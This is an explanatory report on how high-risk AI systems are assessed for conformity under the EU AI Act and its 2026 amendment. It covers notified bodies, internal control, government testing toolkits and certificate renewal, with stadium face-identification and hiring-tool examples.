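# Independent Assessment of High-Risk AI Systems and Free Government Testing Toolkits

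## What does it mean to assess a high-risk AI system for conformity?

Conformity assessment means showing whether a product, process, organisation or person meets requirements written in advance. Manufacturers of lifts, toys and medical devices have long had to deal with it. The European Union's 2024 AI Act extends it to "high-risk" AI systems, which the law singles out for strict requirements because of their effect on health, safety or fundamental rights. Depending on the system, either the company that built it or an outside body that the company pays does the assessment. Governments, notably those of Singapore, the UK, the US and Japan, also provide free software for companies to test their own systems, and some public bodies test systems that companies submit.

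Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and notes that the result can be negative. The AI Act defines it more narrowly, as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, documentation and human oversight. Under both definitions, a system can only be assessed against stated requirements. An assessor therefore cannot certify that a system is "fair" in the everyday sense, only that it meets a given rule about, say, differences in error rates between groups. Many of the detailed rules are to come from harmonised standards, which are European technical standards cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one,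 its system is presumed to conform to the legal requirements that the standard covers.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses the broader term "assurance" for any way of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, even when there is no fixed requirement to meet.

### What "high-risk" means

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or the use it serves. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out the current rules for both routes. Under the product route, the system must be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, covered by one of the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. That law must also already require an outside body to assess the product.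 Components that serve only convenience, efficiency or quality control do not count unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, courts and elections. A provider is the company or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells or uses it under its own name. It can argue that its system falls within a listed area but poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document that judgement and register the system. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption.

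Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, object to the product route. They work at Germany's national accreditation body, so they know conformity assessment from the inside but also have a professional interest in it. They argue that the AI Act borrows its risk classes from older product laws, whose drafters did not consider what dangers AI might add to a product. If the older law lets a manufacturer assess its own product without an outside body, the AI inside is not high-risk, even when it performs a safety function. I think this reads the text correctly, and the Act's preamble acknowledges that product laws may miss risks specific to AI.

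"High-risk" therefore describes a use, and has little to do with how capable a model is. A small statistical model that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while even the most capable general-purpose language model is not unless someone offers it for a listed use. The Act covers the most capable models in a separate chapter, under "systemic risk". If a company builds an applicant-ranking tool on top of one, the tool is high-risk and the company is its provider. Classification depends largely on the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

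None of these requirements is binding yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Guidance on which systems count as high-risk is also late. The Act required it by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, and the Commission describes the examples in it as not exhaustive.

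### Two examples

Suppose a software company sells a football club a face-identification system. Cameras at the gates photograph visitors, and the software compares each face with a list of people the club has banned. The Act calls this remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparison with a reference database. It is on the Annex III list, which excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who she claims to be, such as a gate that checks a season-ticket holder's face against her own stored photograph.

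Mistakes at the stadium run in two directions, since the system can miss a banned visitor or flag an innocent one. If it wrongly flags one visitor in a thousand, a crowd of 40,000 produces about 40 false alarms per match. (Annex III covers biometric systems only where other law permits their use, and the Act bans most real-time police use in public places. The example assumes that the club runs the system itself, and lawfully.)

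The other example is a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants for recruiters. Annex III lists systems that filter applications and evaluate candidates. Ranking people by their predicted performance also looks very much like profiling, so a provider would struggle to claim the exemption for minor tasks.

A tester who knows the identities of the people scanned can count how often a face recognition system is wrong about who is on the banned list. The tester can't count a hiring system's errors in the same way, because nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have done the job better than the person hired.

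### Assessment by the provider, a customer or a third party

When the software company's own engineers measure the stadium system's error rate, they carry out a first-party assessment. The assessment is still first-party if the company brings in a consultant who works on its behalf and under its control. If the club tests the system before signing the contract, that is a second-party assessment, because the club has an interest in the system as a user. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in the system as a user.

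ISO/IEC classify regulators that protect consumers and the public as second parties, along with consumer groups and government purchasing offices. A test by a public body is therefore not automatically a third-party test, though it may be just as free of the provider's influence.

The same vocabulary defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. An assessor that no AI company owns or directs can still favour a client whose repeat business it wants.

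Under EU law, internal control is the procedure in which a provider assesses its own system without an outside body. The provider checks that its technical documentation meets the legal requirements and that its development process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. It also verifies its quality management system, the documented procedures by which it designs, tests, monitors and corrects its systems. Some high-risk systems can go through internal control, while others need an outside body.

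### Testing, inspection, audit, certification and accreditation

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes conformity assessment as a sequence of steps. Someone gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit. Someone then decides whether the evidence demonstrates that the object meets the requirements and, if it does, issues a statement saying so, called an attestation. The name of the attestation depends on who issues it.

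| Activity | Who does it | To what | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | A laboratory, either the provider's own or an outside one | One or more characteristics of a system, under a set procedure | Test report |
| Inspection | An inspector from any of the parties | A product, design or installation | Inspection report |
| Audit | An internal or external auditor | Usually a management system and its records | Audit report |
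| Declaration | The provider | Its own system | Declaration of conformity |
| Certification | A third-party certification body | A product, process, management system or person | Certificate |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body | An assessment body's competence and impartiality | Accreditation certificate |

For the hiring tool, a test might run several thousand old applications through the software and compare how men and women fare. At the stadium, an inspector might check whether the cameras are mounted at the height and in the light that the instructions call for, and would rely more on professional judgement than a laboratory does. An auditor would visit the software company and examine its records to see whether staff tested each new version as the company's procedures require.

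A test report can support a verdict on an AI system, but only for the characteristics someone chose to measure, and it contains no verdict on the system as a whole. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element cannot show that the pot is electrically safe. Similarly, a hiring tool that passes a test for sex bias may never have been tested for age bias.

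Software is also harder to assess because nobody can test it exhaustively. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, describes how outside assessors under the older EU directives expected manufacturers of medical software devices to submit their whole quality system for assessment, because they thought product checks alone gave too little assurance. Current law no longer requires this, yet according to the report, no manufacturer of such devices is known to have chosen the lighter route. This is a good reason to treat audits as more than paperwork, although makers of AI hiring tools lack the medical software field's long experience with them.

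A management system certificate covers how a company runs its work and does not show that any particular product performs well. An attestation is also not a legal guarantee. Under the AI Act, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity under its sole responsibility, even when an outside body has issued a certificate.

Carnahan and Phelps write that a provider's own declaration of conformity generally suits cases where a failure to conform would have minor consequences, or where there are suitable penalties and ways to remove bad products from the market. High-risk AI systems hardly meet the first condition. Where the EU accepts internal control for them, it relies heavily on what authorities can do after the sale.

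### The chain of checks

Only a notified body may carry out a legally required third-party assessment. A notified body is an assessment body that an EU member state has designated for this purpose. To become one, a body applies to its country's notifying authority and states which procedures and types of AI system it claims to be competent for. It attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one, or other documentary evidence if it does not.

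The national accreditation body issues that certificate. Each country has only one, which Jacobs and colleagues describe as a non-profit public authority. It examines the assessment body against the ISO/IEC standard for its kind of work: 17025 for testing laboratories, 17020 for inspection bodies, 17021-1 for certifiers of management systems, and 17065 for certifiers of products. The European association of accreditation bodies prefers 17065 for the AI Act's main outside procedure, because the procedure includes a review of technical documentation as well as an audit. This preference is not binding. Accreditation also covers only specific activities, so a laboratory's accreditation for testing toys is not evidence of its competence in face identification.

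The notifying authority then informs the European Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the body is accredited and two months if it is not. Accreditation bodies, at the top of this chain, follow the standard ISO/IEC 17011. They attest to their own compliance, which peer assessment by other accreditation bodies can support.

Of these organisations, only the notified body normally examines the AI system, while those above it examine the notified body. Under internal control, none of them is involved, and the remaining outside check is the market surveillance authority, the national authority that polices products already on the market.

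A system also needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change made after sale that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If the software company retrains its face-matching model in a way it had not planned for, it may need a new assessment.

### Testing toolkits and government test services

A testing toolkit is free software and guidance from a public body, which a company uses to test its own system. The company chooses which version of the system to test, supplies the data, sets the options and decides whether anyone else sees the result. This is first-party testing even though the software comes from a public body, and that body may never learn that the test took place.

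In a government test service, a public body tests systems using data and equipment it controls. The software company would hand over its face-matching program, and the public body would run it on photographs the company has never seen. Withholding the test data keeps a provider from tuning its system to the test, which a provider using a toolkit and its own data can do without intending to.

People often use "government testing" to mean both toolkits and test services, which makes a toolkit seem to offer more assurance than it does. A company that has run a government's software on its own data can truthfully say that it used an official tool, but a customer may think the government tested the product. A test service is also limited, because it only produces a test result. Somebody still has to judge whether the system meets all the other requirements, including those on documentation and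 human oversight.

Private firms also sell third-party testing, but their client is the company whose product is being tested. BSI, the British standards body, offers independent testing of algorithms, models and datasets, according to the UK government.

Providers, buyers and legislators have to weigh what an outside assessment adds to a company's own tests with free public tools against its drawbacks. An outside assessor can choose tests that the company would have avoided, ask for documents and data, and refuse a certificate. But the company pays fees, waits for the assessment, and reveals trade secrets to outsiders. Neither option is guaranteed to be good. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum estimate that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. It also found, in September 2025, that no organisation accredited by UKAS, the UK's national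 accreditation service, issued any of the existing certifications in AI assurance.

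## Which high-risk systems must be assessed by an outside body?

Of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, only biometrics can require an outside assessor. Under Article 43, providers of all other listed systems check their own systems, a procedure called internal control. A biometric system must be assessed by an outside organisation, called a notified body, unless its provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which the European Commission can adopt when standards are missing. AI in regulated products goes through the procedure in the product's own law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, rewrote the paragraph of Article 43 on products and did not change the other procedures.

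| System | Procedure | Notified body? |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit and education | Internal control | No |
| Biometrics, with standards or common specifications fully applied | Internal control or a notified body, as the provider prefers | Optional |
| Biometrics, with standards missing or only partly applied | Audit of the quality management system and review of the technical documentation | Yes |
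| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices | The product law's procedure, plus the AI Act's requirements | Usually, but some laws let a manufacturer that applies harmonised standards do without |
| Products in Section B of Annex I, such as vehicles, aircraft and machinery | The product law's procedure | Depends on that law |

### The hiring tool and the stadium system

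The hiring tool falls under employment, the fourth area in Annex III, so the provider runs the internal control procedure, signs the declaration of conformity and starts selling, whether or not standards exist. Jacobs and colleagues point out that internal control includes only a one-time check of the quality management system, while the procedure with a notified body includes continuing surveillance of it. A provider can still hire an outside auditor, and an employer can require one by contract, but only the provider's own assessment counts in law.

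According to the Act's preamble, legislators limited outside assessment in the first phase because professional certifiers know product safety, while hiring and credit systems pose different kinds of risk. This explanation concerns the availability of qualified assessors and does not show that a biased ranking of applicants does less harm than a misidentified face. The Commission can later extend assessment by notified bodies to the other listed uses through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block. It must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

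The 2026 amendment did not take that step. It introduced a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess, and the only codes for listed uses cover biometric systems for remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. The stadium system comes under remote identification. The codes also cover the underlying technology, so a body that wants to assess the stadium system must seek designation both for remote identification and for systems that process images and video.

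Whether the software company needs an outside body depends on the harmonised standards. If the rules applied today, it would need one. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one standard, on quality management, as published that month and the rest as still in development.

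Applying that standard would not let the stadium company use the internal route. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, while the company would have to apply standards for everything the Act requires of the system itself. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists separate drafts on risk management; logging, transparency and human oversight; accuracy and robustness; cybersecurity; data quality; and bias. None of these had reached public consultation in early 2026, and the standards organisations aimed to finish them by the end of the year.

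Once the standards are complete and the Commission has cited them in the Official Journal, the company can assess its own face-matching software if it follows them in full. Outside assessment would then no longer be compulsory for biometrics, the only listed use that requires it. A detailed standard leaves a provider less room for interpretation, which is an argument for allowing self-assessment. But the company would still decide whether its error rates satisfy the standard, and no outside body would have to check that decision before the software is first used.

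A market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place when police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system.

A provider can avoid both procedures by claiming the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 make clear that providers must interpret such exemptions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. In November 2025, the Commission had also proposed to stop requiring providers that claim the exemption to register their systems. Data protection authorities, consumer groups and doctors objected, according to a European Union briefing of March 2026. The final law keeps the registration duty but requires less information, so regulators and researchers will still be able to see who has used the exemption.

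### AI inside products

Annex I divides product laws into two sections. Section A includes the laws on toys, lifts, medical devices, boats and radio equipment. A provider of high-risk AI in one of these products follows the assessment procedure in that product's law, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. If the product also serves a use listed in Annex III, the product procedure takes precedence. For example, a medical device that recognises patients' emotions would go through the medical device procedure even though Annex III lists emotion recognition.

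The AI Act's own assessment rules do not apply to products covered by the laws in Section B, which include those on vehicles and civil aviation. These sector laws are supposed to incorporate matching requirements eventually. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B and obliges the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that must apply by 2 August 2028. Anything written about AI in machinery before July 2026, including the examples in Jacobs and colleagues' article, therefore needs checking against the amendment. According to the same March briefing, the Standing Committee of European Doctors has warned that revisions to other sector laws, such as the Medical Devices Regulation, could also stop the AI Act's safeguards from applying to the products they cover.

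AI in a product is high-risk only if the product law already requires outside assessment. The amended Article 43(3) expressly provides that a manufacturer does not have to choose third-party assessment merely because its product contains a high-risk AI system as a safety component, if the product law does not require it.

Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside body by applying harmonised standards. A toy maker, for example, can assess its own toy if it follows the toy standards, but must otherwise send it to a notified body. If the toy contains a high-risk AI system, the maker can still assess the toy itself only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. As long as the AI standards are incomplete, the maker will need a notified body.

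On a literal reading of Article 6, such a toy would not be high-risk, because the law does not strictly require an outside body if the maker can avoid one by following standards. Jacobs and colleagues argue against this reading because it would leave no use for the clause on when manufacturers of high-risk products may use the standards option. The amendment strengthens their case, since its new sentences refer to high-risk products whose makers rely on harmonised standards. On their reading, many more toys and boats with AI safety components count as high-risk.

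The amendment also narrows the class. A product that needs an outside assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety no longer meets the condition. For example, a wireless device does not become high-risk just because a laboratory has to check whether its transmitter interferes with the radio spectrum.

### What the outside body must check

EU product laws mostly build their procedures from eight standard modules, lettered A to H, some of which have variants. In module A the manufacturer controls its own production. In module B a notified body examines a specimen of the product, and in module H it approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system. Jacobs and colleagues listed the modules that manufacturers may choose for each product category in the Section A laws, and found all eight in use. The AI Act's own procedure with a notified body most resembles module H1,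 which combines a full quality system audit with an examination of the design. Among the Section A laws, only those on lifts and cableways offer H1.

Many manufacturers could therefore take a route that the legislators had not designed with AI in mind. A manufacturer that combines module B with module C, for example, has a notified body examine the product once and then guarantees that later units match the approved specimen. Under the 2024 text, nobody had to audit how the manufacturer retrains its model or responds to complaints. Jacobs and colleagues consider this a serious fault. A system that keeps learning can get worse after the inspection, for instance when its own outputs skew the data it learns from. An opaque system may behave in ways that a single inspection doesn't reveal. In both cases, much depends on how the company responds to unexpected behaviour.

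The Commission's November 2025 proposal added the missing audit but deleted the sentence that required checks of the technical documentation and, where needed, tests. Jacobs and colleagues objected that an outside body could then have approved the company's procedures under module H without examining the AI system.

The final text removes that objection. The amended Article 43(3) adds the audit and later surveillance of the quality management system, and keeps the provisions on documentation and tests that the proposal would have dropped. Jacobs and colleagues' article came out on 17 July 2026, a week before the Official Journal published the final text, and discusses only the proposal, so its criticism on this point does not apply to the law now in force. To limit duplication, a provider may include the AI Act's quality management requirements in the quality system that product law already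 requires.

The amended paragraph requires a quality system audit in every case involving a product, and the provisions it refers to assume that a notified body carries out the audit. But the paragraph also allows some manufacturers to proceed without a notified body, and it does not specify who audits their quality systems. The manufacturers probably do so themselves, since the option would otherwise mean little, but the Commission's guidance, due by 1 August 2027, ought to clarify this.

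The Commission may also limit specific AI Act requirements where a Section A law already gives equal or better protection. It must adopt delegated acts specifying those cases by 2 August 2027, and the overall level of protection must not fall. How much an assessor will examine in a medical device, for example, therefore depends partly on acts the Commission still has to write.

Under a transitional arrangement, a notified body already designated under a Section A law may assess high-risk AI in products covered by that law if its earlier designation process covered certain AI Act conditions on independence and competence. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. It can use a single application where the product law provides for one, and one AI Act designation then covers all the Section A laws for which the body is designated.

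The amendment's preamble describes the transitional power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the product rules take effect. But the article itself sets only a deadline for applying. A body that applies on time and is still waiting for a decision in August 2028 could face a dispute over whether it may carry out assessments, which would also affect its clients.

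### Where product classes miss AI risks

The amended audit rules apply only to AI classed as high-risk, and under Article 6 that classification can depend on the product containing the AI. For example, the Recreational Craft Directive sets assessment procedures partly by a boat's size and design category. A manufacturer needs a notified body for a 15-metre yacht built for the open sea, but can rely on its own production control for a small boat in the category for the calmest water. If both boats use the same AI system as a safety component for steering, the system is high-risk on the yacht but not on the small boat.

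Relying on the boat's category makes some sense, because it reflects that a steering failure far from shore is likely to be worse than one on a lake. But the category leaves out any danger that the AI itself adds, which is what Jacobs and colleagues object to.

Some sector laws partly make up for this. The Machinery Regulation requires third-party assessment for safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Jacobs and colleagues describe this as a workaround, because the protection comes from the Machinery Regulation and not from Article 6. The requirement also covers only self-evolving systems, and most other product laws have no comparable provision. Now that machinery is in Section B, the third-party requirement remains in the Machinery Regulation, and the content of the AI requirements will depend on the Commission's delegated acts.

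The most troubling gap that Jacobs and colleagues found concerns custom-made medical devices. EU law sorts medical devices into classes by risk, with class III the highest, and normally requires a notified body to assess devices in the upper classes. It exempts custom-made devices, except class III implants. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs a treatment decision which could cause death or irreversible harm. The software belongs in class III, but it is not an implant, so no notified body has to assess it. AI used as a safety component in such a device is therefore not high-risk under the AI Act, and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and their providers, including internal control, do not apply.

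Jacobs and colleagues call for an urgent correction. The 2026 amendment did not make one, because it kept the condition that the product must require third-party assessment. The gap is probably narrow for now. The Medical Devices Regulation defines "custom-made" devices as those made to a written prescription for a particular patient, so diagnostic software sold to many hospitals does not qualify. But AI developers hope to offer treatment tailored to individual patients, and the exemption would cover more products if they succeed. Manufacturers still have a reason to be careful, because completing the required procedure does not protect them against product liability claims.

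### Systems under the AI Office

Under the new Article 75(1e), the AI Office, part of the European Commission, is responsible for assessing and testing the high-risk systems under its supervision that need a third-party assessment before sale. It supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with certain exceptions, and systems that are, or belong to, a very large online platform or search engine.

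The Commission must entrust this work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, instead of using the AI Office's own staff. The provider applies to the Commission but pays the notified body directly. The Commission still has some control over the body, because it can withdraw the task at once if the body performs badly.

Few systems are likely to take this path. For companies that build on their own models, the AI Office's responsibility excludes products covered by Annex I, and among the listed uses, only biometrics can require an outside body. A developer that sold a stadium identification system based on its own general-purpose model would apply to the Commission. The software company in the example, which uses a specialised face-matching model, would engage a notified body itself.

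### When the rules start, and which systems escape them

The rules for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for products on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The Commission had proposed that the rules start after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, six months later for listed uses and twelve months later for products, with the current dates as the latest possible start. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the start tied to the standards. The new dates are fixed, as CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, had requested.

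With fixed dates, the rules will apply whether or not the standards are ready. Late standards would not hurt the hiring tool's provider much, since it would still assess its own system, though with less guidance. The stadium company would have to find a notified body, and so would a toy maker that had counted on self-assessment. Late standards therefore lead to more outside assessment when assessors have the fewest agreed standards to work from.

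Systems already on the market can stay there without an assessment. Under the amendment's preamble, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the start date may keep selling that type and model as long as the design does not change. If the software company sells its system to one club in November 2027, it could sell the same system to other clubs in 2029 without a conformity assessment. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. For systems intended for public authorities, it ends in any case on 2 August 2030.

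This exemption seems generous for software, but software changes more often than lifts do. A provider that wants to keep the exemption has a reason not to change its model's design, even when a newer design would make fewer mistakes. The text does not specify how much retraining counts as a significant change, and companies will probably test the limit.

### Rules outside the EU

South Korea encourages outside assessment of high-risk systems but does not require it. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI that overlaps with the EU's list in areas including hiring, credit and medical devices. Companies are expected to try to obtain outside verification or certification of these systems beforehand, and public bodies are to give priority to products that have it. This gives companies that want government customers a reason to seek an outside assessment.

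New York City is stricter than the EU about outside assessment of hiring tools. Employers there may not use an automated hiring tool covered by the city's law unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. A provider selling the same applicant-ranking software in Paris and New York would not need an outside assessor for the French customer, but the New York customer would need an audit before using it.

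## What does an outside assessor do, from application to renewal?

If the AI standards are still incomplete when the rules start, the software company will have to take its stadium system to a notified body under Annex VII of the AI Act. The notified body must approve both the company's quality management system and the technical documentation of its face-matching software. The requirement starts only in December 2027, so the nearest guide to practice is the older procedure for medical devices. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, draws several comparisons with that procedure in a non-binding guide to conformity assessment.

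### The application

The company can choose any notified body whose designation covers its type of system, and it then submits two applications. The application for the quality management system includes the procedures, a list of every AI system the company develops under them, and the technical documentation for each. The application for the technical documentation covers only the stadium system. In both, the company declares in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, so it cannot apply to several at once and keep the most lenient decision.

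According to AESIA, notified bodies often reject an application before the assessment begins because they can see that the product will not pass, and they accept it only after the manufacturer corrects the faults. In Spain, medical devices took about 6 to 12 months on average to go from application to approval, and more recently the wait has reached 18 months. With an 18-month wait, the software company would have had to apply in June 2026 to have its certificate by 2 December 2027.

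### The audit of the quality management system

The auditor compares the company's procedures with Article 17 of the Act, which AESIA divides into 13 elements, including a system for monitoring products after sale. For the stadium system, the auditor might ask who approves a new version of the model, which tests it must pass first, and what staff do when a club reports that the software has flagged an innocent visitor. A small company can have simpler procedures than a large one, but they must still give the required level of protection. At the end, the notified body sends the company a decision with its conclusions and reasons.

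An auditor can approve good procedures that nobody follows. The risk is greatest before the system is sold, because the company has no complaints or incident records to show. Later audits are the main remedy. The company must also tell the notified body about any planned change to its procedures or to the list of AI systems they cover, and the notified body decides whether the change requires reassessment.

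### The technical documentation

Annex IV of the Act lists what the technical documentation must contain. For the stadium system, the company would explain where its training photographs came from, how its staff labelled and cleaned them, what the software optimises for and which trade-offs the designers accepted. It would describe the cybersecurity measures, the risk management system and how stewards can oversee the software. It would also enclose signed and dated test reports, state how accurate the system is for particular groups of people, and justify its choice of performance measures. Small companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

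The file must include a copy of the EU declaration of conformity, but the company cannot complete the declaration at this point because it has to identify the certificate, which the notified body has yet to issue. Presumably the company adds the declaration afterwards.

Documentation can be complete and truthful and still describe a weak test. The company might have measured its error rate on well-lit portraits of people facing the camera, while the gate cameras film people in hats walking through the rain. An assessor who knows face recognition would notice the mismatch, unlike one who only checks that every heading has text under it.

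### Data, tests and the model

Besides the documents, the assessor gets full access to the training, validation and test data where this is relevant and necessary for its work, if appropriate through a remote connection. Developers use training data to set the model's parameters, validation data to tune it, and test data to check it separately before sale. The assessor might look for people who appear in both the training and the test photographs, because a model tends to do better on faces from its training data, which would inflate the test result. It might also check whether the photographs resemble those from real stadium gates. If they do, the company benefits from a legal presumption that its data suit the setting in which clubs will use the system.

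If doubts remain, the assessor can ask the company for more evidence or more tests. If the company's tests still do not satisfy the assessor, it must carry out suitable tests itself. An assessor convinced by the company's tests can therefore approve the stadium system without running it.

The assessor can get access to the model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable means of checking conformity, finding them insufficient, and making a reasoned request. Laws on trade secrets and intellectual property still apply. Annex VII does not specify who decides whether the assessor has exhausted the other means, so the company could dispute the request. But it would risk not getting a certificate, since the assessor cannot issue one without being satisfied that the system conforms.

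How much an assessor does can vary considerably between cases. CEN-CENELEC finds that the procedure matches module H1 of the EU product rules when the notified body reviews only the documentation and the quality system. When the body can also access the data sets, the procedure comes closer to the product examination in module B. A club that wants to know how closely the assessor examined the software should ask for the assessor's conclusions as well as the certificate.

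### The decision

If the system passes, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". The certificate identifies the provider and the system, gives the examination's conclusions and states any conditions. For example, the notified body could limit the certificate to gates with a minimum level of lighting. The company then signs its declaration of conformity, adds the notified body's number to the CE marking (the mark that shows a product meets EU rules), and registers the system in an EU database. The entry includes a copy of the certificate and its expiry date.

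If the system fails, the notified body must give detailed reasons. If the training data are the problem, it must explain what is wrong with them, and the company must retrain the model before applying again. AESIA says that after any refusal, a company cannot reapply without changing the system or the documentation. Notified bodies must also tell one another about the certificates they refuse, which makes it harder for a company to take a rejected product to a less demanding assessor.

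Article 44 requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions, including decisions to issue a certificate. It does not specify who hears the appeal or who can bring one. The company could presumably challenge a refusal, but it is much less clear whether a visitor whom the system had wrongly flagged could challenge the certificate.

Some systems can go into use before the assessor has finished. A market surveillance authority can authorise this for a limited period if there are exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life, and it concludes that the system meets the requirements. Other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object. In an emergency, police can start using a system first and request authorisation during or after use. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system immediately and discard the results.

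### What internal control leaves out

The provider of the hiring tool follows Annex VI of the Act, which has four short points. The technical documentation must contain the same information as the stadium system's, and the provider examines it against the same requirements.

| Step | With a notified body (Annex VII) | Internal control (Annex VI) |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Two applications to one notified body | None |
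| Quality management system | The notified body audits it | The provider checks it |
| Technical documentation | The notified body examines it, with access to data | The provider examines it |
| Further tests | The notified body can demand or run them | The provider decides |
| Access to the model | On reasoned request, as a last resort | No outsider has access |
| Outcome | Certificate or reasoned refusal, with a right of appeal | The provider's own conclusion |
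| Period of validity | Up to four years for listed uses | No expiry date |
| Audits after sale | Periodic, by the notified body | None by a notified body |
| Later changes | The notified body decides whether they need a new assessment | The provider decides |
| CE marking | With the notified body's number | Without a number |

AESIA advises the provider to have qualified staff who know the system check its development process and monitoring against the documentation. It also advises the provider to record every check so that the market surveillance authority can see the record on request. According to AESIA, a provider that has carried out these checks has completed and passed the assessment.

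Annex VI has no procedure for systems that fail the assessment. If the hiring tool's developers find that it ranks older applicants too low, they should correct it before signing the declaration, but they don't have to tell anyone outside the company about the first result.

### After the certificate

A certificate for a listed use such as the stadium system lasts at most four years, and one for AI in a product at most five. The notified body can set a shorter period. It can extend the certificate for up to the same maximum again, but only after a reassessment.

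In the meantime, the notified body periodically audits the company to check whether it follows its approved procedures. It can visit the premises where staff develop and test the software, and run additional tests on the certified system. After each audit, it writes a report for the company. Jacobs and colleagues consider this surveillance essential, because whether an organisation does what its procedures require only becomes clear over time.

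Annex VII requires "periodic" audits but does not specify how often, and it does not mention unannounced visits. The rules for medical devices are stricter on both points. According to AESIA, they include annual audits, unannounced inspections, and a review and recertification every five years. An assessor of AI systems that audited only once in four years might argue that it had met the letter of Annex VII, although "periodic" suggests more frequent audits.

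The company also has to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing experience from actual use, partly from customers, to find out whether the system still meets the requirements and whether it needs correcting. At the stadium, stewards discover a false alarm when they check the visitor's identity. But when the software fails to recognise a banned visitor, he usually walks in and nobody records an error. A company that relied on the clubs' reports could therefore track false alarms closely without noticing that missed matches were becoming more common. To measure missed matches, it would have to stage tests, for instance by adding volunteers to the banned list and sending them through the gates.

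If the notified body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the company corrects the fault by a deadline the notified body sets. It must also inform the national authority and the other notified bodies of a suspension or withdrawal. The notified body can act only on faults it knows about. The company must share all necessary information with it, but Annex VII does not give clubs or visitors a way to report errors to it directly.

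A certificate can also come into doubt if the notified body that issued it loses its designation. The certificate can remain valid for a time under certain conditions. One condition is that another notified body agrees in writing to take immediate responsibility for the systems and completes its own assessment within 12 months.

### Changes to a certified system

Almost all software is updated after sale, but only a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Under Article 3, an unplanned change counts as substantial only if it actually affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The Act's preamble sets a lower threshold by including any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment even if only one existing customer uses it.

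Under Annex VII, the company must tell the notified body about any intended change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. A supplement remains valid only as long as the certificate does.

The company can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes in advance. It has to describe them in the technical documentation, explain how the system will continue to comply, and include the related test reports. Article 43 expressly exempts planned changes from a new assessment for systems that "continue to learn" after sale. A model that the company retrains in-house and sends out as an update may not fit that description. However, Article 3 excludes planned changes from the definition of a substantial modification for every kind of system, so planned retraining probably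 doesn't require a new assessment either.

Suppose the company retrains its face-matching model every month. Its documentation could specify in advance the sources of new photographs, the model's architecture and a test that every version must pass before release. The test might allow at most one false alarm per thousand visitors and cap missed matches, with separate limits for men, women and different age groups. The certificate would cover any version that passed, and the company would hold back any that failed. Over four years, the certificate could cover 48 updates, even though the assessor's initial examination covered only the original version.

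The limits have to be absolute. If the plan instead allowed each version to raise the false alarm rate by 2% over the previous month's, 48 monthly updates could each comply with the plan and still multiply the rate by 1.02^48, or about 2.6. A crowd of 40,000 would then produce about 103 false alarms instead of 40.

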